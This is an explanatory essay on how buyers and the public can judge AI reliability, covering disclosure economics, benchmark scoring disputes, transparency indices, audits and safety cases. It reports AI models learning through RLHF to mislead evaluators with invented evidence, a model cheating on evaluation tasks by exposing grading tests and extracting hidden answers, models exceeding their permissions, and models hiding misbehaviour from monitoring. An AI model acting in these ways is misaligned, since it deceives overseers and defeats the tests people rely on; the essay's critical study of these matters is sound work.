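Buyers can verify some claims, such as a score on a public test. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that sellers will voluntarily disclose nearly all such facts, because buyers will take silence as a bad sign. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose five developers know that their systems are right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Each can publish its figure or stay silent, but none can lie. If all of them stay silent, buyers expect 70%, so the two best developers gain by publishing. The remaining three average 60%, which gives the developer at 70% a reason to publish. The last two then average 55%, so the developer at 60% publishes too. Only the developer at 50% stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its system is the least accurate.

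This argument assumes that publishing costs little, that buyers know the developer has the figure, and that they draw the right conclusion when it is missing. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the last assumption in a laboratory. One player saw a number and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players with low numbers tended to stay silent, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence.

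If buyers in the example assumed that a system with no published accuracy was average, they would think the worst one was 70% accurate instead of 50%, and its developer would benefit from publishing nothing. AI developers can also choose which test scores to publish, so buyers may not realise that any are missing.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, review evidence from other markets that unravelling, in which even sellers of worse products end up disclosing voluntarily, is often incomplete. When nutrition labels are voluntary, for example, makers of healthier food tend to use them and makers of less healthy food often don't. Compulsory labels shifted demand because they made the bad figures visible too.

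### A test designed to persuade

A developer can also mislead people with a true statement by choosing a test that a bad system can pass. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of persuasion in 2011, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the result honestly to a judge.

In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 systems are reliable. A buyer will adopt a system only if it has at least a 50% chance of being reliable. Without a test, the chance is 30%, so she adopts none. The table shows how many systems she adopts under different tests, depending on whether she knows the rule for passing or takes "passed" to mean "reliable".

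| Systems that pass | Share of passes that are reliable | Adopted if she knows the rule | Adopted if "passed" means "reliable" to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 reliable ones | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 30 reliable and 30 unreliable | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 30 reliable and 31 unreliable | 49% | 0 | 61 |
| All 100 | 30% | 0 | 100 |

Developers sell twice as many systems with the second test as with the accurate one, and half of those systems are unreliable. A buyer who knows the rule correctly believes that a system that passed has an even chance of being reliable, so she is not deceived. The result also gives her some information, since all 40 systems that fail are unreliable. But if a bad system harms her as much as a good one benefits her, the 30 good and 30 bad systems cancel out, and she is no better off than if she had adopted none.

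A buyer who takes "passed" to mean "reliable" is deceived about 30 of the 60 systems she buys. Her mistake also removes the only limit on how lenient the test can be. If the test passed one more bad system, an informed buyer would stop buying altogether, but she would buy that one too.

### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

In economics, a "lemon" is a bad product that buyers can't tell from a good one, a term from George Akerlof's 1970 paper about used cars. These buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars withdraw from the market, which lowers the average further. Developers of good AI systems therefore have a strong reason to prove their systems' quality, which gives developers of bad systems a reason to imitate the proof.

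Erlei and colleagues tested how buyers cope with this problem. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw accuracy scores, but a third of the bad systems had the same high scores as the good ones.

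The table shows the share of delegated decisions that went to a bad system. The last column shows the share expected if people avoided every system with a low score and chose at random among those with high scores.

| Bad systems among the ten | Names only | Accuracy scores | Random choice among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

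When six of the ten systems were bad, people used the scores about as well as anyone could. The paper describes their choices as 15 percentage points worse than they should have been in that case, and 55 points worse when nine were bad. But it seems to have compared the high-scoring bad systems with all ten systems, including those people should already have ruled out. Against the benchmark in the table, the gaps are about 1 and 10 points. When three systems were bad, people did better than the scores alone can explain.

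Participants were worse at deciding whether to delegate at all. With nine bad systems, a high-scoring one would be right only about 34% of the time on average, while people are usually right 50% to 60% of the time on such tasks. Participants should have stopped delegating in that case, but accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated. The scores helped them make about 1.2 more correct decisions in every ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were, but there was no significant gain when nine were.

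Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which let them identify the good one with certainty. They made about three more correct decisions in every ten than people who saw only names, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence or a wish to stay in control may explain why they didn't delegate more.

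The experiment probably exaggerates how much a buyer's choice matters, because a system that is right 15% of the time on questions with two possible answers is far worse than guessing at random. The experiment also can't show whether unravelling would occur, because the researchers simulated the sellers and decided what each would disclose.

### When an explanation makes the reader worse off

In standard economic theory, extra information can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average if she knows how it was produced, because she can always ignore it. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that explanations from a fallible AI can lower welfare because people misjudge how much the explanations reveal.

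In one experiment, 257 Chinese medical students each worked through 15 cases, trying to pick the right drug from five. They divided 100 percentage points among the drugs to show how likely each was to be right, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. They earned more for accurate probabilities. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases, and about half the students also saw its explanations.

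When the AI was right, students with explanations gave the correct drug an average probability of 93.7%, compared with 87.4% for those without. When it was wrong, the figures were 9.4% and 14.3%. Explanations therefore raised the probability by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The paper presents its results as evidence against requiring explanations, but because the AI was usually right, explanations improved the students' answers by about 3.3 points on average.

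If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good only when the AI was right less than 44% of the time. For students who were more accurate but less confident than most, explanations helped by 3.6 points when the AI was right and harmed by 12.4 when it was wrong. To benefit overall, these students would need an AI that was right at least 78% of the time, so this AI's explanations may have done them slightly more harm than good.

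The evidence that any group lost overall is weak. An earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports that this group gained 1.0 point, but its formula gives a loss of 0.7. For the most accurate quarter of students, it reports a loss of 2.0 points, but the formula gives a gain of 0.4. The safest conclusion is that the best students got little or no benefit from explanations.

Khanna and colleagues also estimate that explaining every recommendation would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and that explaining recommendations only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. These sums don't follow from their assumptions. Improving 500 million diagnoses by 3.3 percentage points, at $11,000 per error, would save about $180 billion, a hundred times as much as they report. The selective policy could still be better, but hospitals would have to measure doctors' competence and withhold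 explanations from the more competent ones.

When the AI gave correct advice with an explanation, the students changed their answers as if it were right 88% of the time. The figure was 79% when the advice was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%, so most of the excess trust did not come from the explanations. Explanations raised trust by similar amounts whether the advice was correct or wrong, so they did little to warn students about bad advice. By contrast, Khanna and colleagues cite research by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, who found that explanations helped accurate financial advice spread between people, partly because correct answers came with richer explanations.

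Adding percentages to the AI's advice did not prevent explanations from doing harm. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the probability students assigned to the correct drug by 6.6 points if the advice included percentages and by 3.1 points if it was a flat recommendation. However, students who saw explanations still assigned the correct drug a higher probability with percentages (11.6%) than with a flat recommendation (7.3%).

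Other recent medical studies disagree about who is at risk from AI explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations helped lay users when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong, but that experienced primary care doctors benefited either way. This may not contradict Khanna and colleagues' result for their best students, who were accurate for students but had much less experience than those doctors.

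### Models trained to win approval

A language model can learn to be persuasive even if its developer wants it to be accurate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters judge a model's answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. If raters approve of answers that only sound right, training rewards the model for producing them. Raters without medical knowledge, for example, might prefer incorrect diet advice with a neat explanation about enzymes to correct advice with a clumsier explanation.

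*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. The team asked 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and 10 students who could program, to judge the models' work from before and after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question. The programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

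The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers. The team trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one based on judgments of the same kind of task and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which stood in for human approval.

| Task and training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
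|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers became hardly any more accurate. After the first kind of reading training, people misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than guessing. The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

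Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on running a few tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same problem.

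Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training, but later work casts doubt on that claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the software had cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their usual length during training. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passages, so they could only judge whether the reading model's arguments sounded good. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

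Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or other details of the setup as well as on the missing text.

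Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three kinds of training and didn't repeat the experiment with human judges. Their criticism applies less to the programming result. The software cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But the researchers say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

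Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said shortened text is common in training software and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long sources. They stand by their conclusion but accept that people may disagree about whether the deception was unintended.

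The dispute is mainly about why the models became misleading. The human judges did accept more wrong answers after the models were trained, even though the judges could consult the full passage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can become misleading when they can't learn the right answer and their reward depends on how convincing they sound, but it doesn't show how often commercial training creates those conditions. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on user feedback has already made some commercial systems more misleading.

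## Developers' safety reports and test scores

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, rates three models on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. All three are "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and none is "High" for AI self-improvement.

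A system card covers the whole system, so it can't show the patient whether the advice about fat is right. It could still give her a much better idea of the chatbot's reliability than the warning "can make mistakes" does, if the tests support the claims she reads.

### From a test result to a claim about reliability

A developer makes at least five choices between running a test and describing its product, for example when it wants to show that its chatbot knows medicine.

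| Choice | What the developer does | What differs for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Uses 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions | She leaves out details and has no list of possible answers |
| Conditions | Gives the model several minutes per question | The free version answers in seconds |
| Scoring | Runs each question five times and counts it as right if at least three answers are right | She gets one answer |
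| Threshold | Calls any score above the doctors' average of 90% "expert level" | She needs good advice, not a good exam result |
| Wording | Advertises "expert-level medical knowledge" | She sees none of the details above |

If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of being right, at least three out of five will be right about 94% of the time. The developer can truthfully report that its model scored 94% on an exam where doctors average 90%, and the system card may include every detail in the table. But a single answer to an exam question is wrong one time in five, even when the model has several minutes to think. Nobody has measured how often the free version is wrong about a patient's diet.

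In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells customers they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Its evidence includes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

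The result is encouraging for situations like that one, but the test doesn't measure ordinary mistakes, which can ruin a delegated task without the model exceeding its permissions. A score of zero also doesn't rule out failures, since no failures in 100 runs, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The 48% is for Sol without its production safeguards, so it may overstate how much safer customers became by switching.

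*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of 13 developers published tests of their main model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts others would need to reproduce the tests. No developer adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from questions the model had already seen.

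### One model with three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model can keep running.

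The estimate for Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had run in the same software.

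| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate is beyond the range the tasks can measure |

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that steals the answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which raised its upper limit to more than five years of full-time work.

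The figures of 270 hours and 11.3 hours are misleading without the scoring rule, the intervals and METR's statement that it considers none of the figures robust. A reader who saw only "270 hours" would think that Sol could do nearly seven weeks of a programmer's work, and one who saw only "11.3 hours" would think that METR had measured Sol's ability to within a few minutes. Even a perfect measurement of 11.3 hours would mean that Sol failed half the tasks of that length.

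Some journalists reported this well. eWeek and Transformer both put the scoring problem in their headlines, the latter with *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so people who read only those headlines still learned the most important fact.

METR judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol fell short of "Critical", OpenAI's threshold for the most dangerous level of self-improvement. METR based these judgements on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the time horizon. The statement "outside testers measured the model's time horizon and judged it to be below the Critical threshold" would be true but misleading, because it suggests that the judgement was based on the measurement.

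OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

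The scores come from different harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and carry out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. The table gives results for three of the six settings that control how much the model reasons.

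| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The two published scores also come from different effort settings, because each is the best result for its harness.

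The opening of the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post gives the 99.9% score without naming the harness. News coverage then set that score beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets ran this comparison, including TNW in its own launch coverage. Readers would believe that OpenAI's models had gone from failing the test to mastering it in a few months. The harness label on each score corrects this impression. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

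OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the higher figure. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published before Astra's release, describes running Sol with its reasoning retained and long conversations compressed. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Customers who use those features will want to know how the model performs with them. But then the fair comparison for Astra's 99.9% is Sol's score with similar features, not 7.8%.

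ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its maker's tools. The foundation now publishes both, clearly labelled.

Neither score supports the belief that Astra can handle any unfamiliar problem. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real tasks lack.

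### A test in which many of the tasks were broken

In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and hidden tests check the results. Its public version has 731 tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* as a replacement for an older test that had become unreliable. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

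In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the full set), and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the full set is broken, but this could be too low because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely.

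The audit shows that the 80.3% score is weak evidence of how many such programming jobs the best model can do, though someone who saw only the score would believe it could do four out of five. Some tests reject working solutions for not matching details that the instructions never mentioned, while others check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks. If the engineers are right that only 482 tasks were sound, at least 105 of those passes came from broken tasks. The model's pass rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed every broken task and 338 sound ones, to 100%, if it passed every sound task.

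A test that is too strict can make a model look less capable than it is. A buyer loses little from this error, but a developer that uses the score to decide whether the model is capable enough to be dangerous could wrongly conclude that it isn't. OpenAI says that test results like these inform its decisions about safety and release.

Other organisations also relied on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the scores to "ground AI safety discussions", and that they gave a clearer signal than the older test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

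Unlike in the other two cases, careful reading would not have helped at first. METR and ARC Prize published the correcting details alongside their scores, but developers had been reporting SWE-bench Pro scores for months before the count of broken tasks came out.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores their developers on how much they disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

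The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, apparently the latest edition. IBM scored 95, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The AI Index report (2026) from HAI, Stanford's institute for AI research, summarizes the trend: "AI companies grew less transparent this year."

Most of the 17-point drop in the average score comes from scoring a different set of companies. Among the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the average fell by only about six points, judging from the changes published for eight of them. Seven of the nine scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer offset part of the decline. According to Stanford HAI's own article on the 2025 results, the criteria also changed, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same.

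Some of the decline is real, however. Wan and colleagues list facts that companies disclosed in 2024 and withheld in 2025, including the size of AI21 Labs' training data and the name of OpenAI's computing provider. The number of companies submitting their own reports also fell from 14 to 7.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe. IBM's report, for example, includes its model's results for seven kinds of harm, which range from 0.81 to 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. The indicator asks only whether a company tested for risks before release and published the results, so results of 0.21 would have earned the same point. The results that Wan and colleagues quote are also for Granite 3.0, although the model they assessed was Granite 3.3. And only five indicators concern the model's risks, so a company could in principle match IBM's 95 without disclosing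 anything about them. (IBM itself earned all five.)

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, cautions against equating transparency with responsibility and discusses "transparency-washing", in which companies use disclosure to appear responsible. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) adds that a company might raise its score by choosing its most transparent model for assessment. It also acknowledges that the bar for points is low, since a company could earn them just by stating that it doesn't share the information in question.

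The 2025 edition made several indicators stricter. For example, a company can no longer earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". The score is now a better measure of useful disclosure, but it still doesn't measure safety.

### Why imperfect reports are worth having

Readers can correct the impression left by the figures of 270 hours, 99.9% or 80.3% only because METR, ARC Prize and OpenAI published the details. If OpenAI had quietly stopped using SWE-bench Pro, other groups might have trusted the benchmark for longer. Outsiders can also find faults in a report that its writers missed, but only if the report is published.

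Publishing a fault puts the developer at a disadvantage. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published capability tests, but only four published risk tests when they released their model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores help sell a product, while reports of risks could lead to lawsuits. Customers and journalists add to the disadvantage if they treat every admission as proof of a worse product.

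Suppose two developers' systems each cause 20 serious incidents a year. One developer monitors its system closely, finds 18 of them and publishes them all. The other does little monitoring, finds 2 and publishes both. A customer who compares the published totals will choose the second developer, which knows less about its own system. This gives the first developer a reason to monitor less closely or publish fewer of the incidents it finds.

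METR applied this reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had seen the model cheat, and OpenAI had told it about internal incidents in which models misbehaved and tried to hide it. This evidence reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to catch more dangerous behaviour. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer such faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

METR is right that a clean report can mean poor monitoring, but its reassurance is less convincing than its argument for candour. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and catching it is only limited evidence that a developer would catch a model that hid its aims well. METR accepts that tests before release can't settle this, because checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

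Outside pressure can improve voluntary reports. When the Index team asked companies to submit their own reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But companies can also stop disclosing information voluntarily, as AI21 Labs and OpenAI did with some facts a year later.

People can credit a developer for reporting a fault and still count the fault against the product. OpenAI's openness with METR is a reason to believe its next report a little more, but it doesn't make Sol any safer for a customer who wants to run it unsupervised on a difficult task.

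## Audits, certificates and safety cases

An outside body can vouch for an AI system more credibly than its developer can because it isn't selling the system, so an audit or certificate looks like stronger evidence than the developer's own safety report. The strength of that evidence depends on how the outside body reached its conclusion, which a certification badge doesn't show.

### How an approval is produced

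Somebody has to settle five things before an auditor can approve an AI system. Each of them can leave the approval almost empty.

| Decision | How it can empty the approval |
|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer picks a lenient one, and auditors who fail their clients lose them |
| Scope | The audit covers data security, while customers worry about wrong answers |
| Access | The auditor reads documents and interviews staff but never tests the system |
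| What can fail | Only missing paperwork counts as a failure |
| What the auditor publishes | Customers see a badge, without the findings or the names of those who failed |

Suppose again that 30 of 100 systems are reliable. If auditors approve 95% of the reliable ones and 90% of the unreliable ones, an approved system has a 31% chance of being reliable, barely more than the 30% a buyer would have assumed without the audit. A refusal would be more useful to the buyer, since it lowers the chance to about 18%, but she can use it only if the auditor publishes refusals. Even a completely honest auditor can produce these results by applying a weak test.

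### Web seals that marked the worse sites

In the early 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals, the badges websites display on their registration and payment pages. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes how it awarded them. Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year. The rules for the seal did not restrict what software a site offered or how much email it sent. TRUSTe relied mainly on the sites' own accounts of their practices and on user complaints. It revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything. It also stopped updating its public complaint reports for almost two years, until a draft of Edelman's paper began to circulate.

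Edelman tested whether sites with the seal were nevertheless safer. He used data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor. The company's software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
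| With the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 1.0% |

An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have TRUSTe's seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 emails a week.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people the seller least wants to attract. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, those who expect to claim are the keenest to buy. A seal works the same way when good and bad sites can get it equally easily. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains much more from a seal than a famous shop whose customers already trust it.

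The data don't show the sites' motives, so other explanations are possible. Sites with sign-up forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple pages can, and they may be more likely to buy seals. When Edelman compared only such complex sites, those with TRUSTe's seal still did significantly worse, but his coefficients suggest they were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy, rather than twice. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

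TRUSTe rejected the findings in a 2006 reply to an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures show that certification took some work, but not that certified sites were safe. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests for spam and spyware covered behaviour that the seal's rules allowed, so a site could fail them without breaking any promise to TRUSTe. Edelman replies that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If he is right, the problem was that the certificate left out much of what its audience cared about.

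Edelman suggests that people kept trusting the seal, and sites kept paying for it, because the first members were reputable companies that gave it a good name, which later members could exploit while the public was slow to notice. The membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. TRUSTe's own terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

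BBBOnLine's seal was harder to get, since applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and satisfy about three dozen rules. Its members look safer in the table, but that comparison rests on only three untrustworthy members, and the difference from other sites is not statistically significant. Few companies wanted the stricter seal. BBBOnLine had issued 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and then closed the programme to new applicants.

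### Checking that becomes a ritual

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting professor Michael Power describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. According to the LSE, where he worked, auditing changed from a neutral way to gather and present evidence into a way to govern organisations.

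Power argues that this kind of checking can turn into a ritual. An auditor who spends a week in a hospital can't easily tell whether the nursing is good, but she can check that the hospital has procedures and signed forms. She therefore checks the hospital's system for controlling quality, and the hospital learns to produce the records she needs. Everybody is reassured because an audit took place, and if a scandal follows, the usual remedy is another audit.

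Power's argument is an interpretation of a broad trend, so it can't show that any particular audit is empty. Records sometimes matter a great deal, as when a hospital ward has to log each dose of a drug. The argument is useful for asking whether an audit's result would have been different if the paperwork had been good but the work bad.

Safety engineers have made the same complaint from experience. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He added that auditors seldom asked whether the safety document they were checking against was any good.

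### Arguing that a system is safe

That document was a safety case, which sets out why a system is safe instead of just recording that somebody followed a procedure. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and environment. British industries adopted safety cases widely after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Detailed rules could not keep up with new technology, so regulators increasingly made operators identify their own hazards and justify how they controlled them.

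A safety case for a chatbot might claim that it is acceptably safe for healthy adults who ask about everyday meals. The argument would list the ways the chatbot could hurt someone, such as giving ordinary diet advice to a person who is seriously ill, and explain what prevents each one. For example, the chatbot might recognise mentions of serious illness and refer users to their doctors. The evidence would include tests of how often it misses such mentions. Unlike a badge, the safety case could show the patient with pancreatic cancer that the claim of safety doesn't cover her and that the chatbot has already failed to do what the argument depends on.

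### The aircraft that was safe on paper

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had ignited on a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. The design flaws were decades old, and the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have exposed them.

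The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

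Three organisations had a chance to notice the danger. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups, but BAE gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. The Ministry of Defence's team failed to read the reports carefully and later classed the hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

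Some of the evidence was also wrong. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although such leaks were occurring about once a fortnight by 2006. The people who maintained the aircraft could have corrected this figure, but few of those at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed, and the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

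Haddon-Cave attributes much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to look for evidence that it isn't, and the safety case became a matter of filling in forms. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases in general had created a culture of "paper safety" and had become "positively dangerous". He complained that they were too long, with a "thud factor" that he said helped consultants justify their invoices, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

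### Tests that could not have found the problem

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines "probative blindness" as a feature of safety activities that give people confidence in safety out of proportion to what the activities reveal about real problems. Rae and Alexander looked for examples in four cases: battery failures on Boeing's 787, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and deaths among workers in an Australian home-insulation programme.

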